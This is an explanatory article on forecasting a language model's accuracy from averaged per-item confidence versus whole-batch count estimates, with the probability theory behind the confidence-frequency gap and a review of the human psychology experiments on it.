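# Two ways to ask a language model how accurate it will be: one estimate for the whole batch, or the average of its confidence on each question

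## Two forecasts of the same score and why they should agree

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, as ChatGPT and Claude do. When given a batch of questions, it will answer nearly all of them in much the same tone, whether it is right or wrong. Its accuracy is the share it gets right, which anyone with an answer key can calculate, but often there is no key. A firm that wants a model to classify ten thousand old contracts doesn't have the correct classifications, because if it did, it wouldn't need the model. Before relying on the output, the firm still needs some idea of whether the model will get 95% of them right or 70%.

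Researchers faced this problem before chatbots, whenever a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into fixed categories) was trained on one collection of data and used on another. The straightforward solution, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) points out, is to label some of the new examples and test the classifier on them. Another method needs no new labels, because it uses the confidence the classifier already attaches to each decision. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) treats the average of those confidences as a natural predictor of accuracy. Any method without new labels has to assume some limit on how the old and new data differ. Otherwise, even complete knowledge of the labeled old data and the unlabeled new data would not determine the accuracy on the new data.

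One can also ask a language model in words how accurate it will be, either by asking how sure it is of each answer and taking the average, or by asking how many answers will be right.

### The estimates and how to ask for them

*Per-item confidence is* the probability that a judge, human or machine, gives for its answer to one question being correct. *Averaged confidence* is the mean of these probabilities over a batch, used as a forecast of the share correct. A *count estimate* is a single direct estimate of how many of the n questions are, or will be, correct. Dividing it by n gives a percentage. There are three kinds of count estimate, which differ in what the judge can see when it makes the estimate.

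| Estimate | What the judge has seen | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Per-item confidence | One question and its own answer | Choose A, B, C or D and state your confidence in the answer, from 0 to 100%. |
| Blind count estimate | A description of the batch | You will get 10 high-school physics questions. How many will you answer correctly? |
| Answer-free count estimate | All the questions, no answers | "Read the questions and estimate how many you can answer correctly" |
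| After-the-fact count estimate | All the questions and its own answers | "Answer the following 10 questions and estimate how many were answered correctly" |

The per-item wording follows a prompt in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), where the sample question asks for the capital of Australia. The last two wordings come from *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), who gave models ten questions at a time. In their answer-free procedure, the model gives its estimate and its answers in separate prompts.

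The *confidence-frequency gap* is the averaged confidence minus the count estimate, in percentage points. Psychologists call the phenomenon the confidence-frequency effect. People often show a positive gap, meaning their count estimate is lower than their averaged confidence.

### Why a coherent judge has no gap

Suppose a judge gives probability p₁ to its first answer being right, p₂ to its second, and so on up to pₙ. Let K be the number of right answers. Then the expected share correct is

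E[K]/n = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

The right-hand side is the averaged confidence. The left-hand side is what a count estimate should report, if the judge reports its expectation.

Imagine a table with one row for every way the batch could turn out and one column for every question. A cell holds 1 if the answer is right in that outcome and 0 if it is wrong, and the judge assigns each row a probability. The average of the first column, weighted by these probabilities, is the total probability of the rows where the first answer is right, which is p₁. The same holds for the other columns, so adding the column averages gives the sum of the confidences. Adding across each row instead gives the number of right answers in that outcome, and the weighted average of those numbers is the expected count. Both methods add the same weighted cells in a different order, so the sum of the confidences equals the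 expected count.

That argument doesn't depend on how the columns relate to each other. In *Linearity of Expectation*, a chapter of their textbook, Lehman, Leighton and Meyer prove the result for any collection of events, whether or not they are independent. Meyer (2013) gives an extreme example in a set of lecture slides. Diners sit around a revolving tray with one dish in front of each, and somebody spins it at random. Either everybody gets their original dish back or nobody does, so the outcomes depend on each other completely, yet the expected number of diners who get their dish back is still one. A batch of questions about a single passage comes close to this, because the model has either understood the passage or misread it.

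Suppose the judge's confidences on ten questions are 95, 95, 90, 90, 80, 80, 65, 55, 40 and 30%. The average is 72%, so the expected number of right answers is 7.2. If the questions are independent, the variance of that number is the sum of the terms pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 1.52, and the standard deviation is about 1.2 questions. Now suppose the judge's confidence is 72% on each of ten questions that are either all answered correctly or all answered incorrectly. The expected number is still 7.2, because dependence between questions doesn't affect it, but the only possible results are 10 and 0, so the standard deviation rises to about 4.5 questions.

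The identity applies to beliefs based on the same information. A blind count estimate is based on less information than an averaged confidence, so the two should differ if a batch turns out harder than its description suggested. But a coherent judge cannot expect them to always differ in the same direction. If it could foresee that its item confidences would average ten points above its blind count, it would have reason to raise the count immediately. Over many fairly described batches, the differences should therefore roughly cancel. The same holds for a count given before answering and confidences given afterwards. Working through the questions may change the judge's mind, but it should not know beforehand in which direction.

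Both forecasts must also refer to the same answers. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the correctness of one response from the expected accuracy on a question, which is the share of correct responses over many attempts. It estimates this share from 100 attempts per question. An after-the-fact count covers answers the model has already given, while an answer-free count covers future answers, so for the latter the pᵢ in the identity are the expected accuracies. A model may reasonably be more confident in the answer it happened to give than in its next attempt at the same question, but this difference would look like a gap between the forecasts.

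### Rounding and the most likely count

Rounding is one of two legitimate reasons for the forecasts to differ slightly. When asked "How many?", a judge that expects 7.2 correct answers out of ten will answer 7, a gap of two percentage points. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes the count by at most half a question, which is five percentage points in a batch of ten and half a point in a batch of a hundred.

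The other reason the two forecasts can differ is that the question about the whole batch is ambiguous. A judge may answer with the most likely score, which can differ from the mean. Suppose its confidence is 95% on each of ten independent answers. The mean score is 9.5, but the most likely score is 10, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, compared with about 0.32 for a score of 9. A judge that gives the most likely score would answer 10, and its average confidence would be five percentage points below that estimate. When confidence is equal across the ten answers, a perfect score is the most likely result if that confidence is 91% or higher.

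This effect is limited when the questions are independent. *The Poisson binomial distribution*, a survey by Tang and Tang (2019), gives Darroch's rule, which says that the most likely count differs from the mean by at most one. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) likewise states that the most likely count and the median are each the mean rounded either down or up. A judge that reports the mean, the median or the most likely count therefore stays within one question of its own averaged confidence. The choice of summary can create a gap of almost ten percentage points on ten questions, but no more than one point on a hundred, so long batches test coherence much more cleanly than short ones.

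Strong dependence between answers removes the limit on how far the most likely count can be from the mean. If ten answers at 72% are either all right or all wrong, the most likely count is 10, almost three questions above the mean. This also raises the count, whereas people's counts are mostly lower than their average confidence implies. The ambiguity between the most likely count and the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the human pattern, at least where confidence is high, but it could hide a similar pattern in a highly confident model. A prompt that asks for the average number of right answers over many such batches, and allows decimals, would avoid both departures from the mean.

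### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

A judge's forecasts can be coherent but inaccurate. Its averaged confidence and its count can both be 90% when it scores 60%. The *signed error* measures such failures. It is the forecast minus the true accuracy, so it is positive for overestimation and negative for underestimation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) calls the signed error of averaged confidence "overconfidence" and reports a value of +9 points for the eleven models tested (88% stated, 79% correct).

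Both forecasts of a batch have the same target, the model's actual accuracy, so the signed error of the averaged confidence minus the signed error of the count is exactly the confidence-frequency gap. If the gap is 20 points, at least one of the forecasts must be off by ten points or more, but the gap doesn't show which one.

Signed errors can cancel across batches. If a forecaster predicts 80% for one batch and 60% for another, and both score 70%, the mean signed error is zero. The *absolute error* of a batch forecast ignores the sign, and its mean here is ten points.

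Most papers on language models report something else, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and share correct within each bin, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an extra one for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. They add the signed measure because ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of how models behave under different prompts, uses both measures for similar reasons. The audit also considers separately whether a model produces a readable confidence at all. If some confidences are missing, the average covers fewer questions than the count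 does.

A forecaster can have no signed error and still have a large expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose it answers 100 questions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 50% confidence, and gets 35 right in each group. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so the average predicts the batch score exactly. Within each group, however, confidence differs from accuracy by 20 points, so the ECE is 20 points. This doesn't affect the estimate of the overall score, but it makes the confidences useless for choosing which answers to check by hand.

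ECE can't be smaller than the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy over the same predictions, because errors that cancel in the difference still count in the ECE. This gives a quick way to check published figures. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answer-free estimates on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, averaged 25% against an accuracy of 36%, with an ECE of 6%. Those averages would require an ECE of at least 11%, so at least one of the three figures is wrong.

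Comparing the two kinds of forecast by ECE, as Xu and colleagues do, can also mislead, because the bins contain single answers, each right or wrong, for per-item confidence, but whole batches, each scored from 0 to 100%, for count estimates. In the earlier example, the forecaster's questions could be divided into ten batches of ten, each with five answers at 90% confidence and five at 50%. Every batch would then have an average confidence of 70%, so all ten would fall in one bin, where the accuracy is also 70%. The ECE would be zero over batches but still 20 points over items, even though the answers and stated confidences are the same. A lower ECE for count estimates than for item confidences may therefore be partly due to the change of unit. A fair comparison would first average the item confidences within each batch.

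### How much chance blurs the score

Even a forecaster who knows the model's true accuracy will miss the observed score, because a batch is only a sample of questions. For questions scored right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share correct and n is the number of questions. The table applies this formula to a model with a true accuracy of 70%. Its last column shows which true accuracies are compatible, at the 95% level, with an observed score of 70%.

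| Questions | Standard deviation of the score | True accuracies compatible with a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 40–89% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 60–78% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 67–73% |

The ranges are Wilson intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, where the common method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is unreliable. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, that method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a model that gets ten out of ten, the method gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72 to 100%.

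Part of this noise comes from which questions are in the batch, and part from the luck of answering them. In Miller's example, the model answers each question once, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The luck of answering then accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Seeing the questions before forecasting removes the first source of noise but not the second. Dependence between questions does matter here, because related questions increase the noise. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

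Noise of this size also inflates the ECE of count estimates. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on ten questions differs from 70% by 11 points on average, so even a perfect forecaster with one batch in each bin would have an ECE of about 11 points. The science subjects in Xu and colleagues' data have 100 to 340 questions each, or 10 to 34 batches, so differences of a few points between methods on one subject mean little.

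Suppose a model's averaged confidence is 80%, its count estimate is 70%, and its true accuracy is 70%. On a batch of ten independent questions, the score will be closer to 80% than to 70% in 38% of cases. With a hundred questions this happens about 11% of the time, and with a thousand almost never. The gap between the two forecasts is unaffected by this noise, and anyone can measure it without an answer key, although repeated runs and changes of wording may still change both forecasts.

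## The gap in human judgment and the theory that predicted it

Psychologists asked people for both forecasts long before anyone asked a language model. They usually used two-choice quiz questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. Participants picked an answer and marked their confidence from 50%, for a pure guess, to 100%. By 1990 dozens of experiments had found overconfidence, meaning that participants' average confidence was higher than the share of questions they answered correctly. Warnings and prize money had done little to reduce it.

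Few researchers had also asked their participants how many answers they thought they had got right. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* quotes Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as crediting May with first reporting, in 1987, that these estimates tend to be low. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed a theory of why they should be low in *Probabilistic Mental Models*. They also named the confidence-frequency effect and measured it in two experiments.

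### How a person arrives at a confidence

The theory is about quick judgments. For example, a German student in the late 1980s is asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. The student first tries to remember the populations. If the student recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn has more than 290,000, the answer must be Bonn, and the student is 100% confident. People can also answer by elimination. Someone who wonders whether a car with the letter P comes from Poland or Portugal may remember that Polish cars carry PL, which leaves Portugal.

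Gigerenzer and colleagues call this a local mental model because it involves only the two objects and the quantity in question. Memory can be wrong, so some answers given with complete certainty will be wrong too. Direct recall is also fairly rare. An earlier study they cite used people's spoken reasoning to estimate that direct recall settled about 19% of general-knowledge questions.

If the student can't recall the answer, they have to infer it by building what the theory calls a probabilistic mental model. They place the two cities in a larger set, the reference class, which might be all cities in Germany. They then look for a cue, a fact that separates the two cities and tends to go with a large population. One cue is whether a city has a football club in the Bundesliga, the top German division. Others are whether it is a state capital, how short its license plate code is (big cities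 usually have one letter), and whether the student has heard of it.

A cue helps only if the student knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. For each city, the student may know that it has a Bundesliga club, know that it has none, or not know, so a pair has nine possible combinations, and the cue works in only two. The theory assumes that people go through cues from the most to the least reliable and stop at the first that works. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga club, so the student would try other cues and might stop at the fact that Bonn was the West German capital.

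The same cue supplies both the answer and the confidence. Its validity is the probability

p(a is larger | the cue favors a over b; R)

where R is the reference class. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the Bundesliga club was the larger one in 91% of the pairs that this cue separated. A student who has absorbed that regularity will pick the city with the club and report a confidence of about 91%. If no cue works, the student guesses and reports 50%.

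In this theory, confidence is a remembered frequency. Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that people learn these frequencies from experience and get them about right, at least on average across a group, and they admit that the assumption is bold. If it holds, average confidence will match accuracy whenever the questions are a fair sample of the reference class.

Quiz questions are seldom representative, because the people who write them look for surprises. One example is whether New York or Rome lies farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong, and Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, explains that temperature, normally a good guide to latitude, fails for this pair. Suppose a cue gives the right answer for 90 of 100 pairs, and an examiner who wants a hard quiz keeps the ten exceptions but only 30 of the ordinary pairs. A student who follows the cue now gets 30 out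 of 40 right, or 75%, but still reports 90% confidence each time, because the student can't tell from any single question whether it was chosen to mislead. The student's average confidence is 15 points too high, even though 90% is the cue's correct accuracy for cities in general.

### Why a count draws on other memories

The question "How many of the last 50 questions did you answer correctly?" is about test scores, so cues such as football clubs and license plates don't help the student answer it. According to the theory, the student now uses a different reference class, sets of similar questions in similar tests, and different cues, chiefly how well such tests went in the past. Another possible cue is the student's average confidence in the answers just given, if the student can still recall it.

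Gigerenzer and colleagues illustrate this with two wine tasters. One gives the other a bottle for each correct guess of where the grapes grew. The guesser can usually name a region with some confidence, but knows that the giver sometimes picks an unusual wine to make things harder, and so expects to be right less often than the confidence in each guess would suggest. If the giver secretly switches to an ordinary assortment, the guesser's confidence in each guess will be about right, but the guesser will still expect tricks and so will underestimate the number of correct guesses.

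The theory therefore predicts that averaged confidence will be too high on a *selected set*, whose questions somebody chose to be hard or misleading, and about right on a *representative set*, drawn at random from a class of things the participants know. The count should be about right on the selected set and too low on the representative one, so it should be lower than averaged confidence on both. If people have learned the frequencies imperfectly, both forecasts may shift up or down, but a gap should remain.

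The theory predicts the direction of the gap by assuming that the tests people remember were harder than a random sample of questions would have been. By the same reasoning, someone who had only taken easy quizzes should estimate that they got more answers right than their average confidence implies. Neither of the 1991 experiments varied participants' earlier experience with tests, so the evidence for this part of the theory is indirect.

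As the previous section showed, a coherent judge has no gap when both forecasts use the same information. The student in the theory remembers that quizzes are tricky but uses that memory only when estimating the count. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) denied that people violate probability theory here. He pointed out that for frequentists, such as the mathematician Richard von Mises, probability concerns long runs of events and has no meaning for a single answer. Subjectivists, such as Bruno de Finetti, allow probabilities for single events but hold that no outcome can prove such a belief wrong.

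De Finetti's view is a good defense of overconfidence, which is a mismatch between belief and fact. It defends the gap less well, because the gap is between two conflicting beliefs that one person holds about the same answers, and subjectivists require a person's beliefs to be consistent.

### The first experiment

Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered 350 questions. For the representative set, Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 possible pairs. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. After each answer, the students marked one of seven confidence levels, from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

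On the selected set, the students got 52.9% right and their confidence averaged 66.7%. Their estimates of how many they got right were too low by only about 1.2 answers out of 50. On the city questions, they got 71.7% right and their average confidence nearly matched at 70.8%, but their estimates of the number correct were too low by about nine out of 50. These estimates were too low in all six blocks of city questions. One student estimated 23 correct answers in a block where the true number was 40. Of the 80 students, 71 underestimated their total on the city questions and eight overestimated it.

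The average estimated count on the selected set looks more accurate than the individual estimates were, because 44 students underestimated and 35 overestimated, so their errors partly canceled. The average also hardly differed between the sets. It was about 50.5% on the general-knowledge questions and 53% on the cities, although the students did 19 points better on the cities. Estimates of "about half" would have been nearly right on the selected set whatever the students' reasons for giving them. The theory would predict such estimates from people who rely on their memory of earlier tests, but half is also the score expected from pure guessing on two-choice questions.

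Gigerenzer and colleagues warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered half of them a chance at 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance in their group. The warning made no detectable difference. The prize slightly raised confidence but not accuracy, and the theory doesn't explain this effect.

They also disclose that they developed parts of the theory after this experiment, so its results are weaker evidence of successful prediction than those of the second experiment, which tested all of those parts independently.

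### The second experiment

The second experiment tested 97 new students on the same general-knowledge questions and on 210 pairs from a new random draw of 21 cities. The instructions now explained that, of all the answers a student gave X% confidence, X% should be correct. Averaged confidence was still higher than the average count for 82 of the 97 students on the selected set and for 83 on the representative set. The instructions should have closed this gap if it had come from students treating confidence as a feeling unrelated to frequency.

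The table compares the two experiments, with signed errors in brackets. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the counts for the first experiment are calculated from its reported errors.

| Experiment and set | Correct | Averaged confidence | Count estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, selected | 52.9 | 66.7 (+13.8) | 50.5 (−2.4) | 16.2 |
| First, representative | 71.7 | 70.8 (−0.9) | 53.2 (−18.5) | 17.6 |
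| Second, selected | 56.2 | 71.6 (+15.4) | 52.0 (−4.2) | 19.6 |
| Second, representative | 75.3 | 78.1 (+2.8) | 63.5 (−11.8) | 14.6 |

In the second experiment, the confidences come from all the students, but the counts come only from the students who judged batches of 50. Among the students who judged batches of 50, the gaps were 18.9 and 15.7 points.

The students' counts were the better forecast of their scores on the general-knowledge questions, but their averaged confidence was better on the city questions. The second result is often overlooked. A table in Gigerenzer's 1991 chapter compares the two kinds of judgment only on the selected sets, where overconfidence seems to vanish when people are asked for a frequency. (The table puts the first experiment's count at 52%, apparently because 1.2 answers out of 50 were recorded as 1.2 percentage points.) The original article states explicitly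 that its theory does not imply that frequency judgments are better calibrated in general. Like confidence judgments, they can be wrong when the questions are not typical of the reference class behind the judgment.

### Was the gap an artifact of the scales?

In the first experiment, students could not report confidence below 50%, but they could give a count as low as zero. A student who suspected a trick question, or had second thoughts after choosing, might have wanted to report 40%. This limit alone could push averaged confidence above the count.

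Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 47 of the 97 students in the second experiment a scale that ran from 0 to 100%. The instructions told them to use the lower half if they chose an answer and then came to think the other was more likely. Only 1.1% of their confidence ratings were below 50%, and one student gave many of those. Twenty-two of the 47 never used the lower half. Overconfidence on the selected set was 14.4 points with the full scale and 16.4 with the half scale. On the cities, it was 3.7 points with the full scale and 1.8 with the half scale. The counts were essentially the same in both groups, so the missing half of the scale cannot explain a gap of 15 to 20 points.

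A subtler objection is that people have a single sense of how well they are doing but translate it differently into percentages and counts. To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues had some students estimate how many answers they had got right after every 50 questions, and others after every 10, 5 or 2. A student judging only two answers can easily remember how confident each one felt and use that to estimate the count. The theory therefore predicts a smaller gap in short batches, whereas a fixed difference in translation should leave the gap unchanged.

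The gap shrank by about 12 points between batches of 50 and batches of two, from 18.9 to 6.9 points on the selected set and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the representative set. Batch length had no significant effect on the confidences or on the share correct, so the gap shrank because the estimated counts rose.

Part of the drop may come from students reporting the most likely count instead of the mean, which can noticeably raise counts in short batches. If the confidences were spread as in the first experiment and the two questions were independent, this would add at most about five points, leaving most of the drop unexplained.

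Higher counts were not always more accurate. Based on the overall averages for confidence and accuracy, a gap of 3.3 points on the cities implies a count of about 75% in batches of two, almost exactly the true score. On the selected set, a gap of 6.9 points implies a count of about 65%, but the students got only 56% right. Short batches brought the count closer to averaged confidence, even where averaged confidence was wrong.

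### A percentage for each level of confidence

Both experiments ended with a judgment that lies between a confidence and a count. The students saw the confidence scale again and estimated, for each level, what percentage of the answers they had placed there were correct. These are the first experiment's averages over both sets of questions:

| Confidence given | Estimated correct | Actually correct |
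|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| 91–99% | 82.7% | 81.6% |
| 81–90% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 71–80% | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| 61–70% | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| 51–60% | 53.7% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 56.3% |

The students expected fewer of their answers to be right than their own confidences implied. Of the answers they had given with 81–90% confidence, they thought 73% were right, which was close to the actual percentage. For confidences between 65% and 95%, the estimated percentage was about 0.87 times the confidence. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, even though its instructions had told students that their confidences and estimated percentages should agree.

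In that experiment, 67 of the 97 students estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100%" answers were correct. When the experimenters pointed out afterwards that this contradicted the instructions, most explained that they had been completely sure each time but knew that some of those answers would turn out wrong. They didn't know which ones, so they didn't know which confidences to lower. A coherent judge could lower all of them a little. If a student expects 93 of 100 such answers to be right and cannot tell them apart, the confidence in each should be 93%.

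The students also described how they had judged their confidence in each answer. They mostly mentioned cues of the kind the theory describes, such as a city being in the Ruhr, where most cities are rather large. Nothing in the interviews suggested that they had used their expected test score when judging single answers.

Weighting each estimated percentage by the number of answers at that level gives another forecast of the total score. Over all 350 questions of the first experiment, this forecast was 64.8%. Averaged confidence was about 70%, the counts averaged about 53%, and the true score was 69.1%. The three forecasts came from the same people judging the same answers, yet they spanned about 17 points.

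If students' frequency judgments were low only because making them brings hard tests to mind, the percentages they gave for each level should be about as low as their counts. They were not, and Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledge this as the exception to an otherwise good fit. Only about five of the 17 points come from students discounting their own confidences. The other 12 appear when students estimate the total for a block themselves, instead of the experimenters adding up their estimates for each level. The comparison is rough because the students gave their counts along the way and their percentages at the end.

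### Which questions are representative?

Other researchers have found the gap too. *Actor–Observer differences in realism in confidence and frequency judgments* (Allwood and Johansson, 2004) lists four further studies from the 1990s and 2000 in which estimates of overall accuracy tended to be lower than confidence, and either more realistic or too low. The question-selection explanation has been more contentious, because the selected sets of 1991 were also much harder than the representative ones. Overconfidence generally grows with difficulty, so difficulty alone might have produced the whole difference between the sets.

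Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to rule out a related problem, that general knowledge and city sizes are different subjects. They picked 50 city questions that were as difficult as the general-knowledge questions and found the same overconfidence on both. This shows that the subject was not responsible, but it cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of difficulty, because picking the hard city questions changes both.

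*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed experiments with two-choice questions. As the theory predicts, average confidence was 73% in both the 95 selected sets and the 35 representative sets, while accuracy was 64% in the selected sets and 72% in the representative ones. The review then compared hard sets matched for difficulty, with 65% correct in each group. Overconfidence was 10 points in the selected sets and five in the representative ones. Selection therefore has an effect beyond difficulty, although random sampling did not remove overconfidence from the harder sets. The review covers confidence in single answers and has no data on people's estimates of how many answers were correct.

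Hoffrage, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, reported further tests in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (2011). In one experiment, 100 students compared pairs from one list of famous people. They found it hard to judge who lived to be older (57.1% correct) and much easier to judge who was born earlier (73.5%). Their overconfidence was 5.2 points on the hard questions and 3.3 on the easy ones. A random set of questions can therefore be nearly as hard as the selected sets of 1991 but produce about a third of their overconfidence.

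Another of his experiments made it less clear what a representative set is. Sixty Austrian students compared American cities by size. Half got pairs from the 75 largest cities and half from the 32 largest. Averaged confidence was within about two points of accuracy for the 75 cities, but 9 to 12 points too high for the 32. Among very large cities, knowing something about a place is a weaker clue to its size, yet the students were more confident there, presumably because they recognized more of the names. Both sets came from a clearly defined class, so random sampling does not seem to be enough for accurate confidence if the researcher's class differs from the one in which people learned their cues.

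At the end, these students also estimated what percentage they had got right in each type of comparison, such as a city they knew something about against one they had never heard of. For the three types whose results Hoffrage reports, the estimates were 10 to 17 points below averaged confidence with both groups of cities. With the 75 cities, the estimates were 11 to 15 points below the true percentages, while averaged confidence was within five points of them. With the 32 cities, the estimates were within three points of the true percentages, and averaged confidence was 10 to 17 points too high.

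## Competing explanations of the human gap

May's study, the earliest to report the gap, tested students' knowledge of psychology. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) reports that the students got 72% of the questions right, their confidence averaged 81%, and they estimated that they had got 63% right. Their average confidence was nine points too high and their estimate was nine points too low, so a full explanation of the gap has to account for both errors. Most of the explanations psychologists have proposed account for one error much better than the other.

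### Judging the case and judging the task

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation in 1992 that doesn't depend on people remembering frequencies. They imagined a sportscaster who predicts the winner of each game, says how confident he is in each prediction, and estimates how many of the predictions will be right. For a single game, the sportscaster compares the arguments for each team. For the total, he considers how hard games are to predict and how his earlier predictions turned out. The two judgments rest on different evidence, so Griffin and Tversky did not expect them to agree.

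Their theory of confidence in single cases separates the strength of evidence from its weight. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force office that funded the work, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where the warmth of the letter is the strength of the evidence and the credibility of the writer is its weight. People respond to the warmth and don't consider the credibility enough. This makes them overconfident when strong evidence has little weight, and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot.

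Coin tosses show how large the error can be. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the question is whether that side is heads. Each head multiplies the odds that it is by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. If both possibilities are equally likely at the start, four heads in five tosses, a surplus of three, give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Eighteen heads in thirty tosses, a surplus of six, give a probability of 92%. The thirty tosses are better evidence, although the five look more convincing because 80% of them were heads. In experiments of this kind, Griffin and Tversky found that people's probabilities were too high for small samples with extreme proportions and too low for large samples with moderate ones.

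In a quiz, strength is how clearly the facts a person remembers favor one answer, and weight is how far such facts can be trusted on that topic. People who neglect weight will be too confident on topics they know little about. Tversky (1992), in the project's final report, calls this account consistent with the gap between confidence and frequency estimates. The account supports that modest claim, since it explains why confidence can be too high and why a frequency estimate need not match it. It does not explain why May's students underestimated their scores by nine points. Someone who considers a test's difficulty and past scores could just as well estimate correctly or too high.

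### The exchange of 1996

Gigerenzer presented the gap as evidence against Kahneman and Tversky's research on errors of judgment. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that their ideas predicted the gap. Since 1979 they had distinguished judging a case by its details (the inside view) from treating it as one of many similar cases whose outcomes are known (the outside view). People prefer the inside view. Students, for example, underestimate how long a project will take even though they know they tend to be too optimistic. In the same way, people can feel confident in every answer while knowing they are often wrong.

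This is close to the theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues, in which single answers and test scores belong to different reference classes. The two positions do differ, although Kahneman and Tversky wrote that they could see no difference on this point. Gigerenzer traced both kinds of judgment to learned frequencies, while Kahneman and Tversky wrote in the same article that judgments of single cases also depend on similarity, analogy and ideas about causes.

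They also disagreed about whether overconfidence is an error. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that most experimenters had told participants to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. A surgeon who gives a patient a 99% chance of recovery, but is right only 75% of the time when that confident, has misinformed the patient, regardless of how philosophers interpret the probability of a single event.

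Their main charge was that Gigerenzer had exaggerated the accuracy of frequency judgments. In one of their earlier experiments, people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of text have "n" as their sixth letter, and later how many end in "ing". Every seven-letter word that ends in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, yet the median estimate for "ing" was nearly three times as high. In a new experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and imagined 1,000 women who fit the description. One group's median estimate was that 13 to 20 of the women were bank tellers, while another group's was that more than 50 were both bank tellers and active feminists.

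Both examples show that people can badly misjudge frequencies. Neither involves people estimating how many of their own answers are right, so they don't show whether such estimates are usually too high or too low. The 1991 experiments had already produced better evidence for the charge, since students' estimates of how many city questions they had answered correctly were far too low.

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that he had never claimed all frequency judgments are valid. The 1991 theory specifies when people will underestimate frequencies, but he objected that the inside and outside views cannot explain when asking for a frequency makes a difference. He was right about the 1991 article, but Kahneman and Tversky had better grounds to complain about his chapter from the same year, which compared the two judgments only on the selected questions.

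Collins compared the papers point by point and concluded that the two sides largely agreed about the gap. The dispute over norms was also narrower than it looked. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* argues that Gigerenzer did not deny that standards for single-case judgments exist, and objected only to researchers assuming them without argument. Gigerenzer (2001) still held that people asked about a single event supply their own reference class, so their answer can differ systematically from a frequency in some other class.

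### When both judgments use the same evidence

Brenner and colleagues tested whether asking for a frequency is enough to lower people's estimates. First, 206 Stanford students rated their personalities on three scales, such as introvert to extrovert. They then answered 78 two-choice questions about their habits, such as whether they enjoyed gambling, and the jobs that would suit them. Another 39 students saw a personality profile. Half predicted the answers of one randomly chosen person with that profile and stated their confidence. The other half predicted what most people with that profile had answered and estimated the size of the majority. Both groups gave these numbers on a scale from 50% to 100%.

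The students who estimated frequencies gave almost the same numbers as those who gave probabilities. At the 10% significance level, the two groups differed on eight of the 78 questions for one profile and on ten for the other, when chance would produce about eight. The estimates averaged 72.1%, but the predictions were right 59.6% of the time, and both groups were equally overconfident.

Both groups seem to have relied on how well an answer fit the profile. Their predictions correlated at 0.96 and 0.89 with other students' judgments of which answer was more typical of each profile. The predictors could have done better by ignoring the profile and estimating how common each answer was among students in general. Other students' estimates of how common the answers were correlated at 0.61 and 0.75 with the real answers, compared with 0.48 and 0.55 for the predictions. So thinking about a whole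 group of people did not lead the predictors to take an outside view.

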